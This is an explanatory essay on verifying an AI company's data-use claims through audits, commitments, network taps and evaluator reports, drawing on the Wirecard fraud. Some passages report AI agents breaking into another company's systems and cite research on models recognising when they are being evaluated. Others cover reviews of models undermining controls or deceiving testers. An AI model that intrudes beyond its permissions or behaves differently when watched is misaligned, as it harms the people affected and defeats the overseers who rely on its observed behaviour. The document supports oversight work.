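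The sampling arithmetic should also apply to AI auditors, as long as A's list of runs is complete and the auditor can recognise a bad run when it opens one. Active learning has long been used in legal work, but the archives in those studies did not change in response to the search. Language models have chosen informative questions in games where the answers were truthful. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI auditor can assign sensible probabilities to business records, whether random draws would deter an organisation that can rehearse against a copy of the auditor, or whether the whole policy would work better than an ordinary keyword search. A fair test would pay one team to hide four forbidden runs in an invented archive of 40,000 and let that team practise against the auditor first.

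## How can the auditor tell whether the data are complete and genuine?

The sampling plan for the hospital case relies on A's own list of 40,000 training runs. If A used B's patient notes in four of them, it could hide this from the auditor in three ways. It could alter the records of those runs, for example by replacing the name of B's dataset with the name of a public one. It could withhold the records, so that the auditor receives a list of only 39,996 runs. Or it could fabricate the whole environment by connecting the auditor to a copy of its systems with no trace of the four runs.

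Human auditors often cannot rule out missing or forged data. The accounting firm KPMG spent almost six months investigating Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that 1.9 billion euros of its cash did not exist. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), published two months before the collapse, states that the firm could not verify whether the documents it received were complete or authentic.

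### Altered records

Commitments are the main defence against alteration. A puts each record through a published formula, called a hash function, that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. A hands over the strings early. When A later produces a record, the auditor repeats the calculation and compares the two strings.

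If a record contains little more than a dataset's name, B could put every name it suspects through the formula and look for a match. To prevent this, A first adds a long random number to each record and reveals that number only to the auditor. A can also reduce the 40,000 strings to one by combining them in pairs, putting each pair through the formula and repeating, which takes 16 rounds. A then needs to hand over only the last string, which fixes all the records, and can prove that any one record was included by supplying at most 16 other strings.

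Commitments would have been useful at Wirecard. The Irish Times (2022) reported that the company's former head of accounting had admitted forging documents that KPMG had asked for about a 50 million euro payment, though he denied any part in the wider fraud. If Wirecard had committed to its records before KPMG asked for them, KPMG could have spotted a document written afterwards. Some contracts also reached KPMG only five days before it finished its report, and it did not check the authenticity of anything that arrived in the last ten days. A joint audit needs a deadline after which new records count in A's favour only if the auditor has time to test them.

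A can make a valid commitment to a false record, for example if an engineer enters a false dataset name when a run starts. The hospital claim also covers the past year, which ended before A signed the plan, so A could have rewritten those records before signing. For that period, the auditor needs old copies that A could not have altered, such as backups or invoices held by another company. From the day of signing, A can commit to each record as it creates it, which would make the next year's audit more reliable.

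### Withheld records

A can also leave a record out of the set it commits to. The auditor then has to find the gap, as KPMG did twice at Wirecard. Wirecard gave KPMG a list of board resolutions and later a resolution that was not on the list, so KPMG could not judge whether the list was complete. Wirecard also told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its 2016 and 2017 meetings with business partners, but EY, Wirecard's regular auditor, then supplied some. An AI auditor could make these comparisons across all of A's files, while a human team would have to check only a few.

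The auditor can also check whether totals agree. Suppose A trains on 256 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. They can supply about 2.24 million processor-hours a year. If the listed runs account for 2.13 million and A attributes the rest to maintenance and idle time, the totals agree to within 5 per cent. Wirecard told KPMG that its subsidiaries accepted differences of up to that size when they checked their partners' figures.

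But if each forbidden run took eight processors for ten hours, all four together used only 320 processor-hours. The unexplained 5 per cent could contain about 1,400 runs of that size. Comparing totals would expose a secret project that occupied a tenth of the cluster, but to find four short runs, the auditor would have to account for every processor hour by hour, and A would have to keep records detailed enough for this.

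Agreement between two sets of figures also proves little if A wrote both. KPMG noticed that the deposits in Wirecard's Asian accounts rose roughly in step with the revenue from its Asian partners, as they should have, but both sets of figures came from Wirecard's own books.

Interviews give the auditor a source that A controls less tightly, since an engineer may mention a folder that nobody listed. Some of the newspaper reports that led to the KPMG inquiry relied on whistleblowers, one of whom said the business booked in Dubai did not seem to match any flow of cash. An AI auditor could interview all of A's engineers separately on the same morning, before they had time to agree on a story. However, most might know nothing about four runs, and those who did might fear for their jobs. Interviewees can also rehearse. KPMG spoke to representatives of two of Wirecard's partner companies in March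 2020. Their account essentially matched what KPMG had already heard, but well-briefed dishonest partners would have given the same impression as honest ones.

### Asking outsiders: the Wirecard case

When the records and the interviewees all come from A, the obvious remedy is to ask a third party, as an accountant might ask a bank whether a company has money there. Accountants call the reply an external confirmation. Such confirmations can still mislead auditors, as they did for years at Wirecard.

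Wirecard said that partner companies processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held money from this business in escrow accounts on its behalf. According to Fortune (2020), EY checked the accounts for 2016 to 2018 using screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee. OCBC, the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold the escrow accounts, later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had one there. KPMG found that the trustee's letters were the only support for about a billion euros of payments. It could trace another 85 million through bank statements, but these came from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

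KPMG asked for original documents, ideally from OCBC itself. NZ Herald's *Wirecard*, which reprints a *Financial Times* reconstruction, describes what followed. Almost two months later Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's second-in-command, told the auditors that the trustee had quit and that 1.9 billion euros had moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO and BPI. In March 2020 he took KPMG and EY staff to branches in Manila, where employees handed over account statements. Letters confirming the balances arrived within two weeks. In April, when the pandemic prevented travel, EY held a video call with people who appeared to be bank employees and showed their identity cards to the camera. Some senior EY staff came to suspect that these people were actors, possibly in a mock-up of a branch.

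Two tests finally exposed the fraud. EY asked Wirecard to transfer 440 million euros from the Philippines to Germany, and the money never arrived. EY also contacted the banks, BPI and BDO, directly. They engaged only after a senior EY employee had spoken to their chief executives. On 16 June, BPI's legal department replied that the documents were "spurious". BDO sent a similar letter the next day, and Wirecard filed for insolvency the following week.

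It is still not entirely clear who forged which documents. In Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims*, BDO's president says the documents carried forged signatures of the bank's officers, while the governor of the Philippine central bank, citing BDO's report, says a BDO marketing officer fabricated a certificate for EY. The head of the Philippines' anti-money-laundering secretariat told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that none of the missing money had ever entered the country's financial system. According to BTW Media, a Munich court later declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void without finally deciding whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

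More reading would probably not have helped. KPMG had 40 forensic accountants on the case, and the decisive evidence was one short email. Unlike the earlier confirmations, that email was one EY had obtained without going through Wirecard. The trustee's letters came from someone Wirecard had introduced, and Marsalek had led the visits to the branches. KPMG had seen this weakness and declined to rely on the March letters until the banks' central offices had confirmed them directly.

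The transfer test also worked because forging a bank statement doesn't give the forger 440 million euros to transfer. EY still came close to approving the accounts. Wirecard's managers kept promising that the money was about to arrive, and on 2 June EY shared a draft approval. A test of this kind needs a deadline after which failure counts against A.

In the hospital case, several outsiders hold records that A cannot rewrite:

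| Who holds the record | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Which machines A rented, and for how long | Runs on A's own machines or on an account the host does not connect with A |
| B | When A copied files from B's systems | Copies that A made afterwards |
| Data broker | Which datasets it sold to A | Sales by brokers the auditor does not know about |
| A's bank | Payments to hosts and brokers | Payments by a sister company |

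The auditor should find the contact details itself and write to someone with the authority to answer. Before the audit starts, A should sign permissions allowing these outsiders to respond, because a cloud host will not normally discuss a customer with a stranger. Each enquiry also reduces A's privacy somewhat, since the outsider learns that someone is checking on A.

The nearest equivalent to the 440-million-euro test would be to repeat part of a training run. Using the data and settings that A has on file, the auditor could retrain the model for a short stretch from one saved version and check whether the result matches a later one. If A had changed the name of the dataset in the record, the result would not match. Small differences between chips can also prevent a match, so A would need to log details such as the hardware, software versions and number of examples processed at a time. The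 test cannot detect a run that A has left off the list.

### A staged environment

The auditor-in-a-box prototype works on data that the two parties send in. One reader of its developers' online account objected that such data are too easy to tamper with, and suggested connecting the box to the data centre so that it could make many queries there. This would make forgery harder. Instead of forging one set of exported files, A would have to make a live system give consistent answers to queries that A did not expect, and keep them consistent as new runs arrive.

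However, the connection still passes through A's network, and A decides what is at the other end. A can copy its real systems and delete the four runs, along with whatever refers to them. Almost everything the auditor saw would be real, so looking for signs that the systems were fake would not help much. The auditor would have to find a reference that A forgot to delete.

Forethought suggests building a system that tries to detect whether its environment is counterfeit, and measuring how often it succeeds. Needham and colleagues tested a related skill in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests of AI models and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about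 83 per cent of the time. The human baseline was 92 per cent. These figures do not transfer directly to an audit, because many of the tests were public benchmarks that nobody had tried to disguise as real work, whereas A would be trying hard to deceive the auditor.

The Wirecard case again suggests caution about data that appear authentic. Late in the inquiry, Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. At the interim stage, KPMG had found nothing in them that raised significant doubts about their authenticity, but it had not finished the analysis or checked how Wirecard had extracted the data. Whether or not the records were genuine, studying them had not revealed what the *Financial Times* later reported, that large parts of the company's Asian business were a sham.

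A useful version of Forethought's prototype would be tested on three kinds of environment: genuine systems, wholly invented ones, and genuine systems with a few records removed. The researchers should report results for each kind separately, because a detector could do well on invented systems and miss every edited one. They should also count false alarms. If one environment in 100 is staged, and a detector catches 90 per cent of staged ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones, only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

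An alarm should therefore lead to another check. For example, B could send an unusual request to A's commercial service at a time A doesn't know in advance, and the auditor could then look for it in the logs. The request would not appear in a frozen copy of A's systems, but it might appear in a copy that A kept up to date. Finding it would therefore show that the auditor is connected to an up-to-date system, but not that the history is intact.

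### Taking the evidence from the cables

Another approach is to collect the evidence before A can edit it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a 2026 working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It describes how rival states could check each other's AI computation without trusting each other's chips. With A as the operator of the computers and B as the verifier, it would work like this:

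1. Network taps, which are devices that copy traffic, sit on the lines between a group of AI computers and the outside. They calculate commitments to the traffic as it passes and send B only those. A watches the outgoing line through a fibre splitter and repeats the calculation to confirm that nothing else leaves.
2. A stores the original traffic and writes a manifest that labels each stretch of it, for example as a file download or a reply to a customer.
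3. B makes the random challenges described earlier, and A enters the matching originals into a secure evaluation environment inside its own building.
4. At least three separate computers in that environment, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, check the originals against the commitments and the manifest. They repeat the computation and look for forbidden uses.
5. If the computers agree, A and B both receive a short result. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

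The taps commit to everything that crosses the line, whereas with ordinary commitments A chooses which records to commit to. If A carried out four secret runs on these machines, the taps would commit to their traffic too, and A would have to explain those commitments in the manifest. A fails the check outright if it cannot produce an original or if the original does not match its commitment.

When a repeated computation gives a different result, the cause is less clear. A may have cheated, but the equipment may also have failed, or A may have logged the wrong settings. A dishonest operator could blame a violation on a glitch, and a nervous verifier could accuse an honest operator of cheating. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to first test the system for typical false alarms, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether error or malice caused the mismatch. The paper doesn't specify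 the details of that procedure, and the whole system is still only a draft design.

If A keeps its datasets inside the monitored group of computers, B's notes may cross the outer line only once. For the hospital claim, A would then also need taps on the storage network, where the training machines fetch their data. The auditor could not search the commitments for B's notes, because a commitment reveals nothing about the contents. But it could have A open the stretches of traffic that the manifest labels as dataset downloads, plus a random selection of the others to catch false labels. Since the checks are automatic and the data stay in A's building, A could probably open far more than the 299 runs in the earlier plan. None of this would help with the past year, because the taps record only traffic sent after they are installed.

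The hardware looks cheap. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a large data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the centre itself. In the worked example, a site that cost about 9.3 billion dollars needs 885,000 dollars of equipment, allowing for a hundred times the expected traffic. Taps on the storage network would add roughly 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, and taps on the fast links between processors 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trading. A must also be unable to bypass the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming at under 1 per cent of the cluster's cost.

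A group of 256 processors, the size of A's cluster in the example above, costs about ten million dollars. Cankaya calculates that its outside traffic while serving customers would be under one gigabit per second, which an ordinary network card can handle, and that the outer tap would cost well under 1 per cent of the group's price. If these percentages hold for such a small site, the taps on the outer line and storage network and the defences against bypassing them would cost at most about 250,000 dollars, excluding the evaluation environment, the engineers and the physical security. The design also requires continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch. One guard post, staffed day and night at 40 dollars an hour, would cost about 350,000 dollars a year, which is more than the taps and defences would cost.

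This would be too expensive for a single hospital contract, but if A sold to sixty hospital groups that shared the cost, each would pay about 10,000 dollars in the first year. The expense would be trivial for a treaty between states. Cankaya aims to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

As a fallback, the working paper considers replacing the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let A prove a computation's result without revealing the data. One existing system needs about 13 minutes on one processor to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 processors in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, B could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's answers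 broke the rules. The proofs would help B check how A uses a model, but they would not show what A had trained it on.

### Showing that nothing happened elsewhere

Even perfect taps cover only the lines they are installed on. An auditor can show that a particular run used a public dataset, because the evidence is all in one place. The hospital claim is that no run anywhere used B's notes. To verify that, the auditor would have to know every place A could have trained a model. Cankaya's designs rely on large concentrations of AI chips being hard to hide, but four short fine-tuning runs don't need one. At three dollars per processor-hour, A could rent the machines for those runs for less than a thousand dollars.

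The auditor-in-a-box developers draw the same distinction. An automated check can show that A followed the rules in the system the check is connected to, but not that A refrained from breaking them in another system. To address this, the developers rely on the human evaluator described earlier, who has wide access and returns periodically to look for new questions. Because the evaluator has looked at the whole organisation, B gets some assurance about the places that no automated check covers.

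This is probably the best available answer, since a person in the building can notice a server room that is missing from the inventory or ask an engineer over lunch what she is working on. But a host may promise wide access and not provide it. Wirecard promised KPMG any data it needed, then delivered some documents months late and kept postponing interviews. The Manila visits show that visiting in person achieves little if the host chooses the route, so the evaluator should decide where to go and arrive without notice. Even then, four visits a year would have only about a 15 per cent chance of catching a two-week violation in progress, so the evaluator would depend mostly on traces left by the violation.

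The auditor can also check for steps that hidden training would require wherever it took place. A would have had to copy the notes out of storage and probably pay for the machines, and it would gain nothing from the training unless it used the resulting model. If B had added a few invented patients to its records before handing them over, the auditor could test whether A's current models were suspiciously good at completing those patients' notes. A clear match would be strong evidence of a breach, even if the auditor never found the machine used for training. Finding no match would be only weak evidence that A had kept its promise, because models do not memorise everything they train on and A might have rewritten the notes first.

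## What should the report say, and who may change it?

Suppose the auditor finishes its checks and has found no training run that used the hospital group's notes, but A refused to open one of its cloud accounts. A report that contained only "no breach found" would be accurate, but B would not learn from it that the auditor couldn't check the account where a breach would have been easiest to hide.

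### The parts of a report

The report should repeat each question exactly as it appears in the plan. If the operator shortens "Did any run active in the period use a file that came from B, whether or not A had edited it?" to "Did A train on patient records?", the question becomes ambiguous again, and A and B can each read the answer in their own favour.

The report should state how confident B can be in each answer. The model's own percentage would be a poor guide, because models estimated probabilities badly in the guessing games described earlier. B learns more from measured results, for example that the auditor recognised 80 of the 100 forbidden runs the two sides invented to test it, and that 299 random checks of A's real runs found no forbidden ones.

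The report should also identify the kind of evidence behind each answer, which the auditor can usually do without revealing what the evidence contains. A "no" might rest on a reply from the cloud host, a training run that the auditor repeated, A's own logs or an engineer's word. The report should disclose who read the evidence, too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated acknowledged in their report that they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents.

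After the answers, the report gives the access statement, any disagreements the parties have not settled, and the limits on use (who may rely on the report and for how long). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, and recommends that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them is no longer true. If A is still making the same claim next year, the hospital report could lapse when A opens another data centre or changes how it logs its runs.

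### Why an answer needs an access statement

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 organisations in A's position have broken their promise. Of those 100, 60 refuse to open the system that holds the evidence, and the auditor catches 36 of the other 40. Of the 900 honest organisations, 90 also refuse to open a system, for instance because it holds another customer's secrets. The auditor will report "no breach found" 964 times, and 64 of those reports, or 6.6 per cent, will clear an organisation that broke its promise.

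An access statement lets B distinguish two groups of reports with very different error rates. When A opened everything, 4 of 814 reports (0.5 per cent) are wrong, compared with 60 of 150 (40 per cent) when A refused access to a system.

The access statement also protects an honest A. In the earlier example, mistakes were serious enough that B should accept A's claim only if the probability of a breach was below 5 per cent. Without an access statement, B would have to reject every report of "no breach found", including those on the 810 honest organisations that opened all their files.

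Some human evaluators of AI companies already publish access statements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of a risk report by Anthropic, lists non-public evidence that METR used, including a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence. Another METR review (2026), of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, summarises Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version.

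The access statement should cover time as well as files, because test results alone don't show how rushed the work was. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. SecureBio made the disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

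Delays can be a problem even when A eventually produces the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI over three visits. Reuters reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An access statement should therefore give the date of each important request and the date A met it.

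### What accountants can contribute

Accountants write two different kinds of report on claims like A's, and a joint audit could use both. Under ISRS 4400, the international standard for agreed-upon procedures, an accountant carries out steps that the client has accepted as suitable and lists the findings from each step, without drawing an overall conclusion. In the hospital case, one entry might read: "We compared the dataset lists of 40,000 runs with the 212 file names that B supplied. No names matched." B has to decide how much weight to give this finding. An engineer would realise that A could have renamed the files, but a hospital board might think the entry clears A.

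ISAE 3000 is the standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. Under this standard, the accountant chooses the tests, weighs the results and gives a conclusion with one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant states an opinion that the claim holds in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and states only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

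Factual findings suit questions that ordinary code can settle, such as whether an unedited file from B appears in a training set or how many datasets have no recorded origin. Anyone who repeats the check should get the same result, so A and B have little to argue about. Deciding whether an invented note derives from one of B's takes judgement, so that question needs a conclusion. An auditor could probably justify only limited assurance on it, because the request policy described earlier could easily miss a breach that involved only four runs.

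Accountants also have standard opinions for cases where something is wrong or missing:

| Opinion | When an accountant gives it | Equivalent in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | There is enough evidence, and the claim holds in all material respects | A opened every system, and the auditor completed its checks and found no breach |
| Qualified | Part of the claim is wrong or impossible to check, but the rest still stands | A has lost one month's test results, so the auditor cannot tell whether A used B's notes to choose between models that month |
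| Adverse | There is enough evidence, and it undermines the claim as a whole | A trained a model on B's notes |
| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence, and the gap could undermine the whole claim | A refused to open a system that could hold a breach |

A and B would have to depart from normal accounting practice in two ways. First, the plan should not set a minimum size for a breach, because a single forbidden run refutes A's claim. Accountants overlook errors too small to affect a reader's decision, and four runs in 40,000 are only 0.01 per cent. Second, the auditor should judge a gap in the evidence by what it could hide. Accountants tend to give a qualified opinion when a gap is small, but if A can choose which system to refuse, it will choose the one containing the breach, however small that system is. If A refuses access to a cloud account with 60 of the 40,000 runs,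 the auditor should issue a disclaimer, because that account could contain the entire breach.

### How much the auditor took on trust

An unmodified opinion gives less assurance if A controlled most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly comment on the properties of a single system. At the higher levels, they make fewer assumptions and examine the whole organisation. The proposal describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

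The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. B would want this level because it is paying for an audit in case A is deceiving it. A joint auditor using present methods could not reach it, because it cannot exclude a staged environment or a missing record. It can still list its assumptions, such as that A's list of runs was complete and that the auditor was connected to the real systems.

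The levels are a proposal for human audits of AI safety, and nobody appears to have tested whether two auditors would assign the same level to the same audit. The paper's many contributors include staff from the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well but would benefit if more companies bought audits.

### The dispute over who controls publication

Nobody seems to have negotiated a report of this kind for an AI auditor. But in October and November 2026, AI companies argued over many of the same terms with human evaluators who were to work inside the companies and publish reports on their safety. The companies were in A's position and the public was in B's, although the public had no say in the contracts.

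In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

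Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said such arguments are hard to settle because the information a company most wants to keep secret can also be what shows how risky its model is.

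On 15 October, Anthropic announced more specific terms. According to Reuters, it is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR has this access, with six people working on Anthropic's hardware and internal systems.

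OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will also publish what it learns, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are its "primary audience".

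The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo's redaction terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives those for an earlier project, in which METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The terms differ considerably:

| Agreement | Who decides what to publish | What the company can keep out | Can the evaluator disclose the gap? |
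|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio (first tier) | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Anything Anthropic does not approve | Not reported |
| Anthropic and METR (third tier) | METR | Narrowly defined information | Yes, and METR can dispute it in public |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood (July–August) | METR and Redwood, but only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
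| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### What A should be allowed to remove

The terms of the monitoring review were the least useful to outsiders. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary and could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything from that summary. METR and Redwood accepted these terms but said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Under the later agreements with Apollo and Transluce, OpenAI can still remove a great deal, but readers should at least learn when a removal matters.

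Transluce's agreement has a different weakness. If Transluce found that an internal-only model was deceiving its testers, it could not publish the result, but it could include it in the unredacted findings that go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This protects against managers who want to hide bad results, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. In a joint audit, the arbitrator named in the contract should hold the unredacted findings.

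A redaction is also different from a refusal of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, based on an early Reuters story, says Anthropic may redact customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. In the later Reuters story, METR cannot see such material at all. METR can still take into account material it has read before Anthropic redacts it, and tell the public whether it matters, but nobody outside Anthropic has weighed material that METR never sees. The access statement should list redactions and refusals separately.

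Critics of OpenAI's agreements worry more about what the evaluators will not see. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four evaluators can read employees' Slack messages.

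OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Apollo Research had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access", less than two months before it announced its more limited pilot.

OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible evaluators when nobody had forced it to. That seems fair, and the reports could still be valuable as long as readers remember that OpenAI helped decide what the evaluators could look at.

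The evaluators had little choice about the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". B is in a stronger position, because A wants its business and B can make the contract depend on an acceptable report.

A company can also influence a report without removing anything from it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their judgement calls reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

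Before A reads the draft report, the operator could give B a commitment to it, so that the arbitrator can later compare the draft with the final version. A would be allowed to correct factual errors and ask the auditor to remove secrets, but not to remove an answer. Wherever the auditor removes something, it would note what kind of information it was and whether it affected the conclusion. If ordinary code already limits the answers to yes, no and cannot tell, A's requests will mostly concern the access statement, which can also reveal secrets, such as the existence of an account.

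### Findings from conversations with staff

Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

In the hospital case, an engineer might tell the auditor that a colleague copied some clinical notes into a folder called misc-7. Under Apollo's rule, the auditor could not report this unless it found the folder or A confirmed the story. The rule protects A from rumour, and the engineer may well be mistaken. But A is least likely to confirm the stories that would damage it most. The right to disclose a refusal partly makes up for this, because B would learn that A had declined to confirm something relevant to the second question.

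The rule could also expose the engineer, since A would learn what someone had told the auditor as soon as the auditor asked for confirmation. Apollo faces a related problem, because OpenAI chooses which employees it can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with something awkward to report would probably not want the company to know first.

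A joint auditor could follow up such a tip more discreetly. It already makes some of its requests at random, so it could ask for misc-7 along with several other folders and give no reason. If it found the notes, the report could cite the files as evidence without mentioning the engineer.

### How A can contest a false alarm

The auditor will sometimes flag an innocent run. The developers of the auditor-in-a-box prototype argue that if a flag is wrong, evidence of the error must exist somewhere. They would give A a fixed period to supply that evidence or to propose a further question whose answer would clear the run. The auditor would consider the appeal inside the TEE, under instructions signed by both sides, which prevents A from using the appeal to smuggle data out and B from using it to widen the audit.

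Suppose the auditor flags a run because one of its training files contains a note that resembles one of B's. A replies that the note comes from a public dataset and supplies the download record. The auditor gets its own copy of the dataset from the publisher, finds the note there and withdraws the flag.

The developers expect to resolve almost any dispute like this, which seems optimistic. An honest A may have lost the download record, and a dishonest one now knows exactly what to forge. The auditor should therefore give most weight to records that A committed to before the flag, and to evidence from outsiders.

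Appeals also need to be very reliable if there are many flags. In the earlier example, the auditor wrongly flagged about 40 runs. If an honest A had a 95 per cent chance of clearing each one, it would clear all 40 only 13 per cent of the time. If a closer second reading had already cut the 40 flags to four, A would clear them all 81 per cent of the time. It would still lose almost one audit in five, so A should be able to take any remaining flags to the arbitrator.

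A dishonest A could keep appealing until the auditor accepted a false explanation. If the auditor wrongly accepts one in 20, and its mistakes are independent, 20 attempts give A a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To expose this, the prototype's developers propose recording every appeal and its outcome in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. After a successful appeal, the model adds a few words about what changed, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." If A were trying explanations until one passed, the log would show many rejected appeals, rather than an honest A's occasional correction that was accepted the first time.

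In a joint audit, A and B might prefer to share the log only with the arbitrator, because a public list of flags could damage A's reputation even if A is honest. They could also limit how many times A may try to explain each flag. With a limit of three, A's chance of getting a false explanation accepted falls to 14 per cent.

However, the log cannot record private rehearsals. If A has already practised its explanation on a copy of the auditor, the log will show a single successful appeal, just as it would for an honest A. Choosing the model at random, as suggested earlier, would also help here, as long as the choice comes after A submits its evidence.

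B should have a right of reply too, because it suffers most from a false clearance. The parties could borrow the English rule on written questions to a joint expert.

### A specimen report

If A refused to open one cloud account and the auditor found no breach elsewhere, the report might look like this. All the details are invented.

Report to A and B under the plan signed on 3 August 2026. Period covered: 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026.

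| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did any run active in the period use a file that came from B, whether or not A had edited it? | Cannot tell | No use found in the systems A opened. A's own logs and training files |
| 2. Did any of those runs use material that a person or a program had made from B's files, such as summaries or invented notes? | Cannot tell | No use found in the systems A opened. The model's judgement of A's training files |
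| 3. Did A use B's files, or material made from them, to choose between versions of a model? | Cannot tell | No use found in the systems A opened. A's own test results |
| 4. Did any of those runs use a dataset whose origin the auditor could not trace? | Yes | Two runs used a broker's dataset with no recorded source |

- Opinion: disclaimer. The system A refused could contain a breach.
- Confidence: in trials, the auditor recognised 80 of 100 forbidden runs. It checked 299 runs at random from those its targeted search had not selected, and found no breach. If it recognises real breaches equally well, there is 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1.3 per cent of the unselected runs in the open systems broke the rules.
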